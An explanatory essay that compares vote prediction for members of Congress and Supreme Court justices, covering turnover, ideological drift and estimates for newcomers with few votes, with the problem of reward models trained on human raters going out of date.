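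### Predicting votes in later Congresses

The model describes each legislator with 25 numbers instead of a single position, and it calculates 25 corresponding numbers for each bill from a summary of its text. It multiplies each of the legislator's numbers by the bill's corresponding number, takes a weighted sum of the products and converts it into the probability of a yes vote. Like a reward model, it can therefore make predictions about a text that nobody has judged.

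The training data covered 685,091 votes on 1,718 bills from 2005 to 2012, excluding the nearly unanimous ones. The researchers first tested the model on held-out bills from the same years, then on bills from the next two Congresses. Some versions also received each party's share of a bill's sponsors.

| Information about the bill | 2005–2012 | 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess yes) | 68.3% | 65.9% | 61.1% |
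| Summary | 83.2% | 77.5% | 69.6% |
| Sponsors' parties | 80.9% | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Summary and sponsors' parties | 86.2% | 83.6% | 71.0% |

The accuracy of the version with both kinds of information fell by 2.6 points in the first later Congress and by 15.2 points in the second. Newcomers did not directly cause either drop, because the researchers tested only legislators who also appeared in the training data.

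These losses don't measure staleness, though, because Kornilova and colleagues did not train a fresh model on the later votes. The later votes were also less lopsided, which made them harder to guess. The best model beat always guessing yes by 17.9 points in the training years, 17.7 points in 2013–2014 and 9.9 points in 2015–2016. By this rough measure, the model kept almost all of its advantage in the first two years and lost nearly half of it in the next two.

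The version that used only summaries became less accurate sooner. Kornilova and colleagues think this is because about 75% of the bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the party in power. If Republicans control Congress, for example, most tax bills will be Republican bills. A model could then learn that Republicans vote for tax bills without learning what makes a tax bill conservative, and it would make mistakes once Democrats started writing them.

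Adding the sponsors' parties supplied some of the missing information and raised accuracy by 3 points in the training years and by 6.1 points in 2013–2014. A model given the sponsors' parties and meaningless placeholder text predicted the 2013–2014 votes better than a model given only the summaries.

A change of party control cannot be the whole explanation. Republicans held the House and Democrats the Senate in 2013–2014, as in 2011–2012. Republicans held both chambers in 2015–2016, as in 2005–2006. The model's training data therefore included both arrangements, though it combined them with others.

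For 2015–2016, Kornilova and colleagues point to a split among House Republicans. The conservative Freedom Caucus had begun to challenge the party's leaders, and Speaker John Boehner eventually lost his position. The sponsor's party is a poorer guide to who will support a bill when a party is divided, and adding the sponsor's party to the summaries raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. Some legislators may have changed their minds, or the split may have exposed disagreements that had not come up in earlier bills.

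The experiment also shows that a model's initial accuracy can be a poor guide to how long it will stay accurate. Kornilova and colleagues trained two simpler models, one on summaries of bills and one on their full text, which were 81.1% and 81.5% accurate on the training years. By 2015–2016, the summary model was right 69.8% of the time and the full-text model only 57.9%, which is worse than always guessing yes. The full text probably contained more patterns specific to the training years. A developer choosing between two equally accurate reward models could test both on a later batch of judgments.

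For a reward model, the closest equivalent to a bill's sponsor is a label showing which chatbot wrote the answer. This label could help explain old judgments, but it would be less useful for predicting new ones. The same two parties sponsor bills in every Congress, but a new chatbot has no past ratings for the model to learn from.

### Turnover in Congress and on the Supreme Court

Leaving out newcomers would exclude more members in the next Congress. Radcliffe and Marriner (2026) report in *How “wave babies” took over Congress* that freshmen will hold at least 109 of the 435 House seats in January 2027, with a few races still undecided. That is the most since at least 1998. The previous high in that period was 96, after the 2010 election.

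Other counts differ slightly. Green and Hunter (2026), in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*, count 102 new House members and 21 new senators. ABC News reports in *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026) that the departures include both retirements and Democratic gains in the midterm elections. By all three counts, about a quarter of the House will change, and by the two that cover the Senate, about a fifth of senators will.

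The Supreme Court changes more slowly. *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) counts 48 justices between 1937 and 2020. The Court has nine seats, so about 39 of them were replacements over 84 terms, or roughly 5% of the Court each year.

We can compare these rates with the Mechanical Turk estimate by converting them to half-lives, assuming that members leave at a constant rate. If a quarter of the House leaves every two years, for example, the half-life is 2 × ln(0.5) / ln(0.75) = 4.8 years.

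| Group | Replaced within two years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, 2015–2017 | 71% | 1.1 years |
| US House, at the 2026 rate | 25% | 4.8 years |
| US Supreme Court, 1937–2020 average | 10% | 13 years |

Even in a year of record turnover, House members stay more than four times as long as Mechanical Turk workers did. Each House member has one vote, so the share of members who leave equals the share of votes that passes to new members. This doesn't hold for paid raters, because a few of them often make most of the judgments.

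### Replacement and conversion in Congress

Political scientists call a composition effect "replacement" and a change within the same members "conversion" or "adaptation." They have studied both as explanations for the growing gap between Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

Keith Poole, who helped develop the Nominate scores, argued in *Changing minds?* (2007) that members adopt a consistent position when they enter Congress and keep it. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, however, report in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (2022) that changes in sitting members' positions account for about half of the recent increase in polarization, using Nominate scores that allow for such changes. Among the earlier studies they review, Theriault attributed about a third of the increase to these changes, while Bonica considered them the main cause in the Senate from 1997 onward.

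All these estimates depend on votes, and Congress votes on different bills every year. If party leaders schedule more votes that divide the parties, members can appear to move apart without changing their views. Moskowitz and colleagues cite an estimate by Lee that changes in the Senate's agenda explain more than a third of the increase in polarization there from 1981 to 2004.

Moskowitz and colleagues used a survey that Project Vote Smart sends to candidates before each election. To hold the questions constant, they used only the 134 yes-or-no items that were identical in all seven election years from 1996 to 2008. They found 698 House candidates who had answered at least twice, including about 28% of the people who served in the House during the period. They estimated positions on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), treating each candidate as a new person in each survey, so nothing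 in the method kept a candidate's position stable from one survey to the next.

The candidates barely moved. Across 611 pairs of surveys from consecutive elections, the average change was 0.004. Republicans became more conservative by an average of 0.008, which was not statistically significant, and the average change for Democrats was 0.000. Moskowitz and colleagues conclude that replacement explains virtually all of the increase in polarization.

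A change of 0.008 at every election would add up to about 0.05 over 12 years, which might matter. But the average did not increase when the researchers added candidates whose answers were further apart in time, though this enlarged the sample only somewhat.

The survey was voluntary, and members who had changed their minds may have been less willing to put their positions on record again. The researchers did at least find that the gap between the parties' voting scores grew about as much among repeat respondents as in the whole House. A survey also measures what candidates are willing to say in public, while a vote can reflect pressure from party leaders, so members could have changed how they voted without changing their stated positions.

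Almost all of the polarization that came from turnover in these years came from new Republicans replacing departing ones. New Democrats also replaced departing Democrats, but this contributed little. High turnover moves a group very far only if the newcomers differ from the people they replace.

Replacement also seems to have contributed more than conversion when the parties in Congress moved closer together in the 1920s, according to *Polarization lost* (2022), which finds different patterns in each party. Ideology in that decade is hard to measure, however. Caughey and Schickler's *Substance and Change in Congressional Ideology* (2016) uses the 1920s as a case study to show that the dimensions behind Nominate scores do not always keep the same ideological meaning.

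### Stable people can still reverse a verdict

A model of someone with a stable ideal point can still go out of date on particular questions. The share of candidates in Moskowitz and colleagues' data who wanted to increase spending on defense intelligence rose from 21% before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to over 70% afterward. Of the 139 candidates whose answers the researchers could compare between 2000 and 2002, 69 switched to supporting an increase and three switched the other way.

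Between 2004 and 2006, the share of candidates who wanted to withdraw US troops from Iraq rose from 31% to 59%. New candidates caused part of this increase, but 22% of the returning candidates switched to supporting withdrawal, and only one switched away from it.

The majority position reversed on both questions, so a model trained on the old answers would have been wrong about most candidates afterward. The candidates' average positions could still stay stable, because the question about Iraq was too new to be among the 134 items used to calculate them, and a change on any one of those items would have had little effect. Movements to the left and to the right could also offset each other. After the large tax cuts of 2001, for example, more candidates wanted to raise taxes on people with high incomes.

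Reward models could have the same problem. Raters whose general preferences are stable might reverse their judgments about travel advice after a war begins, or about a medicine after a safety warning. A developer who tracked only each rater's average position would miss this. It would be better to look for sudden changes on individual topics, and to collect new comparisons on a topic after major news about it.

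### Drift among Supreme Court justices

Justices seem to change more than members of Congress. In *Assessing preference change on the US Supreme Court*, Martin and Quinn (2007) applied their dynamic model to 16 justices who had served at least ten terms and then left the Court, and found significant changes in 14.

*Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) extended the analysis to include justices still serving. Of the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937, 22 drifted.

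| Direction | Justices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 | Harry Blackmun, David Souter, Sandra Day O'Connor |
| Right | 7 | Felix Frankfurter, Hugo Black, Antonin Scalia |
| Both at different times | 3 | William O. Douglas, John M. Harlan II, Warren Burger |
| No significant drift | 4 | Clarence Thomas, Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart |

The two papers share authors and a statistical method and cover many of the same justices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

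Some justices moved a long way. Souter was probably the Court's median justice in his first two terms, but was later closer to its most liberal member than to its center. Frankfurter started slightly left of center and ended as the second most conservative justice. William Rehnquist had an ideal point of 4.22 in 1975, further right than Thomas's 3.45 in 2004. By his last term, Rehnquist was closer to the centrist Anthony Kennedy than to his own 1975 position.

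Justices also shifted at different times. Earl Warren moved left after his first term or so and then stayed there. O'Connor changed little for about ten terms, then gradually moved left.

Epstein and colleagues compared each justice's ideal point with a forecast based on newspaper editorials about the nomination. The typical error was 1.02 in the first term and 1.40 in the tenth, an increase of 37%, though the forecasts still separated liberals from conservatives after a decade.

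Some of this increase may come from the model, because the prior variance of a random walk grows with every term. Under the main settings of Martin and Quinn's 2002 paper, this variance is 1.1 after one term and 2.0 after ten, which alone would widen the spread by 35% (√(2.0/1.1) = 1.35). The justices' votes should correct an assumption that doesn't fit, but with only 26 justices, it is hard to tell how much of the lost precision is real.

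Even a real change in a judge's views may not affect many votes. Scalia became more conservative, but Epstein and colleagues think this probably made little difference to his decisions because he started so far to the right. O'Connor started closer to the center, and in 2003 she cast the fifth vote to uphold the affirmative action program at the University of Michigan's law school. Epstein and colleagues estimate that she would probably have voted against it if her views had not changed, so the change probably affected the result.

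A rater's drift has the same uneven effect. A rater who strongly dislikes long answers and comes to dislike them more will mostly make the same choices, while one who starts out almost indifferent to length may reverse many choices.

### Did the justices move, or did the cases?

Farnsworth (2007) replied to Epstein and colleagues in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*. A contributor to SCOTUSblog's *Academic Round-Up* noted that Farnsworth identified several important limitations of the scores. The contributor thought that justices obviously drift, but doubted that these scores were a good way to measure it.

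One reason for doubt is the identification problem. If all the justices shift together, the model attributes the shift to the cases, so the drift findings describe only how justices moved relative to their colleagues. Blackmun once told a reporter that he was no more liberal than before, and Epstein and colleagues summarize his view as saying that the Court had moved instead of him.

Lei and Rodriguez also question the model's assumption that the mix of cases stays similar over time, because justices choose which cases to hear. They warn that some apparent changes in ideology could reflect changes in the cases, especially after the mid-1990s, when the number of decisions fell sharply.

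The research on Congress strengthens this objection. When researchers estimated positions from votes on changing bills, about half of the increase in polarization seemed to come from legislators changing their positions. When Moskowitz and colleagues used identical survey questions, almost none did. Justices don't answer an identical survey every two years, so we don't know how much of their drift would disappear under the same test. Legislators may look more stable than justices partly because their positions were measured differently.

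Placing justices on a straight line may also be a problem. The most liberal and most conservative justices sometimes vote together for opposite reasons, as the Squad and conservative Republicans do in the House, and the model can then make them look like moderates.

Lei and Rodriguez replaced the line with a circle. Each justice's position is an angle, and the distance between two positions is the smaller angle between them. Suppose a liberal is at −120°, a moderate at 0° and a conservative at 120°. An outcome at 180° is 60° from both the liberal and the conservative, but 180° from the moderate. If the alternative is at 0°, the liberal and the conservative will tend to choose the outcome at 180°, while the moderate will choose the alternative. When the positions are close together, the circle behaves almost like a line.

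Using votes from 1937 to 2021, Lei and Rodriguez found that the circular model fit better in most terms, even after a penalty for complexity. The main exceptions were Burger's time as chief justice and the first few terms under Rehnquist.

The two models differ most on Hugo Black. On the line, he starts as a liberal and gradually becomes a centrist, but on the circle he stays in roughly the same place for most of his career. On the line, Douglas becomes steadily more liberal from 1960, while on the circle he is stable.

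Even in the circular model, Black's estimated position changes abruptly between 1968 and 1969, when Burger replaced Warren as chief justice. With different priors (starting assumptions), his path was smoother, and his estimated position in 1967 was noticeably different.

The two models gave similar results for most of the 48 justices. Without Black and Douglas, Epstein and colleagues' list of drifters would still include 20 of the 26 long-serving justices. But the circular model makes the same assumption about the mix of cases as the standard model, so their agreement does not rule out a change in the cases.

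Some individuals faced similar questions more than once, which gives better evidence of whether their views changed. Blackmun dissented in 1972 when the Court struck down existing death penalty laws. In 1994 he announced that he would no longer "tinker with the machinery of death." The cases were different, but the underlying question was similar enough that a change of mind is the most likely explanation.

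Raters, like justices, can appear to change their views when they haven't. Suppose one rater wants a chatbot to refuse most medical questions and another wants full, direct answers. Both might reject a vague answer that offers a little advice and many warnings. If a new chatbot gives more vague answers, the two raters will agree more often, and a one-dimensional model could make them look more moderate. Asking them why they rejected an answer would show that their reasons differ.

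### From members to raters

Paid raters rarely stay long enough to drift in the way Epstein and colleagues describe. Given the half-life of Mechanical Turk's workforce, only about one worker in 500 would remain after ten years. Career-long drift is more relevant to the officials who write the raters' instructions, if they stay in their jobs. At xAI, where three people ran the training team within about nine months, replacement would probably matter more than drift even among those officials.

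Replacing a rater should usually have less effect than replacing a politician. Voters and presidents choose new members largely for their views, and a change of party can reverse a seat's position on many issues at once. A data vendor normally hires people who can do the work, so departing and arriving raters may have similar preferences. The 2.8-point gap OpenAI measured between familiar and unseen raters fits this expectation, although OpenAI had screened both groups the same way. If a company selected raters by taste or moved the work to another country, the effect would be more like that of an election on Congress.

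The small size of these institutions also matters, because one new justice supplies a ninth of the Court's votes and can change the majority on closely divided issues. Few raters in a large pool have that much influence, but a developer should still check whether a handful of heavy contributors account for an apparent shift in ratings.

Legislators and justices also influence which questions come up. New members can change a party's leadership and therefore which bills reach a vote, so turnover can make a model's predictions less accurate even for the members who stay. Raters don't choose their comparisons, which removes some of this effect. But they still influence them indirectly, because the developer trains the chatbot on their preferences and the next raters compare its answers.

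A developer could separate some of these causes by repeating Kornilova and colleagues' experiment with two additions. The developer would test the old reward model on both returning raters and newcomers, with everyone judging the same new pairs under the same instructions, and compare it with a model trained on fresh judgments. If the old model falls behind the fresh one by 3 points on returning raters and 5 points on newcomers, differences between newcomers and the people they replaced cannot explain the 3-point gap. The extra 2 points would be a reasonable first estimate of the newcomers' effect, provided that the fresh model had learned from enough judgments by both groups.

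## Estimating a new legislator or judge from few votes

Kornilova and colleagues left newcomers out of their test because their model learned about each legislator from that legislator's own votes. This is a cold start problem, the computer science term for having to predict a person's judgments with little or no record of them. Political scientists have worked on it for decades, partly because Supreme Court appointments last for life and presidents want to know beforehand how a nominee will vote.

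### Predictions before the first vote

The simplest evidence of how a new legislator or judge will vote is the person's party. *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* (Segal, 2017) describes a 1961 study in which Stuart Nagel compared the decisions of 313 judges on state and federal supreme courts. Democrats voted significantly more liberally than Republicans in 12 of 15 areas of law. For a federal judge, the appointing president is similar evidence, but it can mislead. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, appointed William Brennan, a Democrat who became one of the US Supreme Court's leading liberals.

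*Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices* (Segal and Cover, 1989) made finer distinctions by using editorials that two left-leaning and two right-leaning newspapers had published about each nominee before the Senate confirmed them. The Segal-Cover score is the share of liberal statements minus the share of conservative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. A nominee with six liberal, two moderate and two conservative statements would score 0.4.

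The scores of 18 justices correlated at 0.80 with how liberally the justices voted in civil liberties cases from 1953 to 1988. *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited* (Segal, Epstein and colleagues, 1995) added earlier and later justices, and Segal later repeated the calculation for the Court under Chief Justice John Roberts. The last column gives an approximate 95% margin of error, calculated from the number of justices.

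| Votes | Justices | Correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1988 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.92 |
| 1946–1992 | 31 | 0.69 | 0.44 to 0.84 |
| Roberts Court, before the 2016 term | 8 | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |

Segal argues that the relationship has strengthened over time. The ranges overlap, so chance could explain the differences, but the last result is still impressive because seven of the eight justices joined the Court after the original study. That test may also have been easier, because if a court consists of two distant camps, a score that only identifies a justice's camp will correlate highly with the votes.

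These correlations show how well the scores rank justices by their overall records, not what share of individual votes they predict. Epstein and Mershon (1996) audited the scores and recommended using them only for overall records in civil liberties cases. Segal and a coauthor later found nearly the same correlation for all cases as for civil liberties cases alone (0.757 against 0.758), but an average over all cases can hide areas where the scores work badly.

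Cameron and Park (2009), in *How Will They Vote?*, improved the predictions by combining the editorials with other evidence. For nominees who had served in Congress, they used their congressional voting scores. For most appeals court judges, they used an estimate based on the president and senators behind the judge's earlier appointment. When nothing better was available, they used the nominating president's score.

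On a scale where higher numbers are more conservative, the editorials alone put Sandra Day O'Connor at 0.07, close to the most liberal Republican senators. Adding the fact that Ronald Reagan had nominated her raised the estimate to 0.39, which was closer to the 0.29 based on her first-year votes.

For justices confirmed after about 1957, the combined score explained 77% of the variation in their average Martin-Quinn scores over their first five years (a correlation of 0.88). It did much worse for earlier justices, and Segal and colleagues also found weaker results for Franklin Roosevelt's and Harry Truman's appointees. Cameron and Park suggest that later presidents may have chosen more predictable nominees. Even the combined score predicted votes in tax cases poorly.

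A good estimate of a nominee's views can also fail to predict later votes because the cases before the Court change. Stanley Reed, a Roosevelt appointee, reliably supported federal regulation of the economy, so he looked liberal when such cases dominated the Court's work. He also deferred to the government on national security. When national security cases became more important during the 1940s, he looked conservative.

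### Donations, speeches and biography

Campaign donations provide evidence about the views of candidates who have never held office. The political scientist Adam Bonica developed scores that place donors and candidates on one scale, on the assumption that donors tend to support candidates with views close to their own. If half of a newcomer's money comes from donors whose other candidates average 0.2, and half from donors whose other candidates average 0.6, a simple estimate for the newcomer is 0.4. Donations to incumbents could be a response to their past votes, but a newcomer has no votes in Congress for donors to reward.

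Lalisse (2022) combined donations with the text of bills and predicted votes in Congress with more than 90% accuracy, although always guessing yes is often right about 80% of the time. The financial interests behind a legislator's campaigns helped to predict votes independently of party. The overall accuracy does not measure how well donations predict the votes of newcomers.

Speeches can be more specific than a party label, but many people have given too few. One early researcher studied the speeches that Louis Brandeis and Pierce Butler gave before joining the Supreme Court to learn their views on economic regulation. Segal points out that this method is hard to use for other nominees. Some, such as David Souter, may have appealed to presidents because they had written and said so little.

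Patil, Myer and colleagues (2019), in *Roll Call Vote Prediction with Knowledge Augmented Models*, tested whether a model could use news articles and biographical facts to predict the votes of legislators whose votes it had never seen. For each Congress from 1999 to 2006, they removed a random 5% of members from the training data. One version of the model used New York Times articles that mentioned the member, and another used Freebase, a public database of facts such as where a person went to school.

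| Method | Accuracy on the hidden members |
|---|---|
| Model with no information about the member | 50.0% |
| Model with news articles | 78.4% to 79.1% |
| Model with Freebase | 83.4% |
| Always guess yes | 83.7% |
| Vote with the majority of the member's party | 84.6% |

Biography clearly helped, but it did no better than always guessing yes. Guessing that members would vote with most of their party did only slightly better, and it isn't a real forecast because the party's majority position is known only after the vote. The test was also easier than predicting real newcomers, because the hidden members were chosen at random and the model had learned from their colleagues' votes in the same Congress. Freebase's facts were also undated, so some may have described events after the votes.

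### How much one vote adds

Once a newcomer starts voting, we can treat the earlier evidence as a prior and update it. Suppose the prior for their ideal point has mean 0 and variance 1, and the slope β is 1 for every question. The probability of a yes vote is then Φ(d), where d is the distance from the question's cutpoint to the newcomer's ideal point.

The amount a vote tells us about the ideal point is its Fisher information:

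information = φ(d)² / [Φ(d) × (1 − Φ(d))]

Here φ(d) is the height of the normal curve, which measures how fast the probability of a yes vote changes as the person's position changes. The denominator is the variance of the vote, which measures how much luck affects it. For a question exactly at the person's own cutpoint, d is 0 and

information = 0.399² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.64

For a question two units away,

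information = 0.054² / (0.977 × 0.023) = 0.13

Each vote adds its information to the inverse of the variance. After n similar votes, the variance is therefore about

1 / (1 + n × information)

Cutting the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 means reducing the variance to 0.25, which requires 3 units of information from the votes.

| Distance from the cutpoint | Chance of the expected vote | Information per vote | Votes needed to halve the uncertainty |
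|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 5 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 7 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 23 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 206 |

Researchers learn almost nothing about a legislator's position from a vote that almost everyone could have predicted, so they may have little idea where a new member of Congress stands even after hundreds of votes on uncontroversial bills.

The figures are slightly optimistic, because nobody knows in advance where a newcomer's cutpoint is. If the first question is at 0, where the prior is centered, an exact calculation gives a variance of 0.68 after one vote, compared with 0.61 from the formula.

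The same arithmetic shows how many votes a prior is worth. If positions have a variance of 1, a score that correlates with them at 0.80 leaves a variance of 0.36 (1 − 0.80²). An editorial-based score that good is worth about three votes with cutpoints at the person's own position, or 14 votes with cutpoints two units away. Cameron and Park's combined score, which explained 77% of the variation, would be worth about five of the nearer votes or 26 of the farther ones.

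We combine the two kinds of evidence by weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose that the estimate from editorials alone is 1, with a variance of 0.36, and the estimate from five votes at the nominee's cutpoint alone is 0. The weights are 2.8 for the editorials and 3.2 for the votes, so the combined estimate is 0.47. With 20 such votes, it would be 0.18. Martin and Quinn's data contain about 73 divided cases per year, so even an excellent prior matters mainly during a justice's first months.

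### Choosing the next question

A developer can choose which pairs a new rater sees, an option researchers do not have with the cases a new justice hears. The developer should therefore be able to learn more from each judgment by choosing later pairs based on the rater's earlier answers.

The procedure starts with a question whose cutpoint is at the prior estimate, here 0. If the person votes yes, the estimate rises to about 0.56, and the next question should have its cutpoint there. A second yes would raise the estimate to about 1, while a no would lower it to about 0.1. This continues until the uncertainty is small enough. Some computerized exams work similarly, giving harder questions to candidates who answer correctly.

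A pair of answers is useful for learning about a rater if it strongly divides people with different tastes and the model predicts about a 50% chance of this rater choosing each answer. The 50% prediction alone is not enough, because two nearly identical answers would also produce it, and the rater's choice between them would reveal nothing about the rater.

Doubling the slope to 2 makes a pair more divisive and quadruples the information at the cutpoint, from 0.64 to 2.5, so two votes would be enough to halve the uncertainty. But for a rater two units from the cutpoint, the same pair provides only 0.002, compared with 0.13 when the slope is 1. So it makes sense to start with moderately divisive pairs and save the most divisive ones until the rater's approximate position is clear.

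Adaptive questions work only if the developer already knows the pairs' slopes and cutpoints, which would have to be estimated from earlier raters. The procedure also chooses pairs that are hard to predict, so a developer would still need a random sample of pairs to measure a reward model's overall accuracy. A developer can learn little about a rater's taste in jokes from the rater's position on caution, so each kind of preference needs its own questions.

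### Newer models of newcomers to Congress

*Align Voting Behavior with Public Statements for Legislator Representation Learning* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on one Congress and tested it on the next, using three pairs of Congresses between 2011 and 2018. The model represents each legislator as a set of numbers learned from votes, party, home state, bill sponsorship and Twitter hashtags. Connections to similar colleagues help the model estimate these numbers for a legislator who has not voted yet.

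Mou and colleagues reported accuracy for returning members and for all members, but not for newcomers alone. The last column is a rough estimate of accuracy for newcomers, assuming they cast a seventh of the votes.

| Method | Returning members | All members | Newcomers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess yes | 76.2% | 77.4% | 85% |
| Older model using votes and bill text | 85.5% | 82.0% | 60% |
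| Kornilova and colleagues' model with sponsors' parties | 86.4% | 84.3% | 72% |
| Mou and colleagues' model | 90.5% | 90.6% | 91% |

If the estimate is about right, both older models did worse on newcomers than always guessing yes, while the new model did about 6 points better, less than half its 14-point advantage on returning members. The difference doesn't show in the overall accuracy because newcomers seem to have voted yes more often, which made their votes easier to guess.

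Public statements can also mislead the model. Senator Harry Reid often used the hashtag #raisethewage, so the model predicted that he would vote for a bill to raise the minimum wage. He voted against it. Mou and colleagues suggest that legislators' actions may not match their words, but Reid may have had a procedural reason. He was the Senate majority leader, and leaders sometimes vote no on a bill they support so that they can bring it back later.

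Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PAR*, trained a model on votes from the 114th Congress (2015–2016), and it was 89.9% accurate on votes from the 115th (2017–2018). They report 77.4% accuracy for always guessing yes and 89.8% for the best earlier model in their comparison. These two figures match Mou and colleagues' averages over three pairs of Congresses, so they may not come from the same test as the 89.9%. The comparison also leaves out Mou and colleagues' full model, which had reached 90.6%.

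A more serious problem with treating the result as a forecast is that the model may have received a summary of some of the votes it was supposed to predict. Feng and colleagues' model learned from ratings of legislators, covering 2015 to 2022, by AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, and Heritage Action, a conservative group. Such groups rate legislators largely by how they vote. Feng and colleagues also did not report results for new members separately.

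### Language models that play legislators

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) used a language model to predict how House members would vote, without training it on votes. The model received a profile of each member with biographical facts, information about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. It then assessed a bill by what the member thought best, what the district wanted and what party leaders wanted. It predicted the votes of party leaders and other influential members first, and used those predictions when predicting everyone else's.

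The votes came from the two Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023. Li and colleagues put them in chronological order, drew the 20 votes from the first 20% and tested the predictions on the last 40%. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the system was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the best competing method. Li and colleagues do not report how often always guessing yes would have been right.

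| Information in the profile | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 91.8% |
| Everything except district information | 90.9% |
| Everything except sponsored bills | 83.6% |
| Everything except past votes | 83.4% |
| Everything except biographical facts | 82.9% |
| No profile | 78.6% |

Twenty votes therefore added 8.4 points, about as much as the member's biography or sponsored bills. Accuracy fell when the researchers included every vote from the training period, perhaps because the long list made the language model use the rest of the profile less. They sampled the 20 votes, so it would be worth testing whether 20 divisive votes work better.

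Li and colleagues present the method as suitable for newly elected members, but they did not test such members separately. The closest substitute is the test that removed past votes from a member's profile, but that profile still included bills the member had sponsored in Congress.

Some of the results may also have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data. OpenAI says that data ends in October 2023, and many of the test votes probably took place before then. To check for this, Li and colleagues replaced the members' names and the bill numbers with random numbers, which lowered accuracy by only 1 point. Swapping the names of members with different views lowered it by 1.7 points. They concluded that the predictions relied mainly on the profiles.

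These checks make it unlikely that the model was recalling how each named member had voted, but they do not rule out subtler leaks. The model could recognize a bill from its text, recall that it passed on a party-line vote, and infer the member's vote from the party in the profile. The biographical facts came from Wikipedia pages as of March 2024, so they could also reflect events after a vote.

The safest test uses votes that take place after the language model's training data ends. The new House in January 2027 will be a good opportunity, since most of its newcomers will never have voted in Congress. Researchers could freeze the language model and the profiles before these members take office, then compare the predictions with always guessing yes and with guessing that each member votes with their party.

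### How far first-year votes can mislead

Even a perfect estimate of a newcomer's position can become a bad forecast. *On the perils of drawing inferences about Supreme Court justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2008) compared the first term with every later term for each of the 26 justices who had joined the Court since 1937 and served at least ten terms.

They used the Martin-Quinn model to calculate the probability that a justice was more conservative in a given later term than in their first term. A probability above 97.5% counted as a significant move to the right, and one below 2.5% as a significant move to the left. By this standard, 22 of the 26 justices differed significantly from their first-term position in more than half of their later terms.

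| Compared with the first term | Justices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More liberal | 11 | Harry Blackmun, David Souter, Earl Warren |
| More conservative | 9 | Felix Frankfurter, Antonin Scalia, Byron White |
| Both at different times | 2 | William O. Douglas, William Rehnquist |
| Little lasting change | 4 | Potter Stewart, Anthony Kennedy, Warren Burger, Frank Murphy |

Only Murphy never differed significantly from his first term. The total of 22 happens to match the number of justices who drifted over their whole careers in the authors' 2007 study, but the lists differ. Burger, for example, drifted both ways but spent most of his career close to where he started.

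The study has little information about the size of the changes. It gives both first-term and later figures only for Blackmun, whose ideal point was 1.86 in his first term and averaged −0.19 afterward. That is a change of about 2 points, or roughly one standard deviation of all justices' scores. He had been known for voting much like Burger, his conservative boyhood friend. Epstein and colleagues suggest measuring the average change for every justice as a next step.

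To see whether the changes mattered, they compared justices' ideal points with the cutpoints of well-known cases. Souter voted in his first term to uphold a ban on using public funds for abortion counseling. The model predicts he would have voted the other way within three terms. In his second term, he joined a 5–4 majority against clergy-led prayer at public school graduations. If the case had come a year earlier, he would probably have voted to allow the prayer, which could have changed the outcome.

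Warren wrote the Court's opinion in Miranda v. Arizona, which requires police to inform suspects of their rights. The model suggests that he would have sided against Miranda in his first year. Rehnquist voted against the government in two criminal cases in which he probably would have sided with it early in his career.

The change made little difference to Scalia's predicted votes. Epstein and colleagues checked three cases, and his predicted vote changed in only one of them, and only for three of his terms.

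These are predictions about votes that never took place, so they depend on the model. Souter's ideal point was only slightly on the liberal side of the cutpoint in the prayer case, so his actual vote could almost as easily have gone the other way.

### The dispute over freshman effects

Political scientists argued for years about whether new justices vote unusually in their first term. Timothy Hagle found in 1993 that most did. In 1998, Sandra Wood and colleagues found that about half of the justices they studied did. Charles Shipan concluded in 2000 that unusual first-term voting was not common enough to be a general pattern.

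Epstein and colleagues agree with Hagle, but they criticize the methods on both sides. Earlier researchers often compared the percentage of conservative votes in a justice's first term with the average for all later terms, which can hide a large change. A justice who supports criminal defendants 10% of the time in the first term and averages 20% afterward may look stable, even if support rose sharply toward the end.

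Raw percentages also depend on which cases a court hears. The journalist Linda Greenhouse noticed that Souter looked especially conservative in his first term partly because the Court heard unusually many criminal cases, where he agreed with Rehnquist most often.

It is unclear why some justices move ideologically and others don't, but Epstein and colleagues mention two ideas from other scholars. Michael Dorf argues that justices who have worked in the executive branch are less likely to change. Lawrence Baum suggests that Republican appointees from outside Washington are more likely to move left than those who lived there. If either is right, a newcomer's biography could help predict both where the newcomer starts and how long an early estimate will stay accurate.

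### Knowing the present and predicting the future

The first-year study is compatible with the results of Cameron and Park, who predicted justices' ten-year averages almost as well as the editorials alone predicted their first year. People can move significantly and still mostly keep their order. Suppose that justices' initial positions have a standard deviation of 2 and each justice then moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Their initial and later positions would still have a correlation of 0.89 (2/√5). A forecast can therefore be good at identifying who will be among the most liberal justices but poor at predicting the close votes that a modest change would flip.

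More votes reduce the uncertainty about where someone is now, but not the uncertainty about where they will move. If each year adds a random step with a variance of 0.1, as in the main version of Martin and Quinn's model, the future variance is

present variance + 0.1 × years ahead

The table shows the resulting standard deviations for someone whose prior variance was 1. All the votes are at the person's own cutpoint.

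| Votes so far | Uncertainty now | One year ahead | Ten years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 1.01 |

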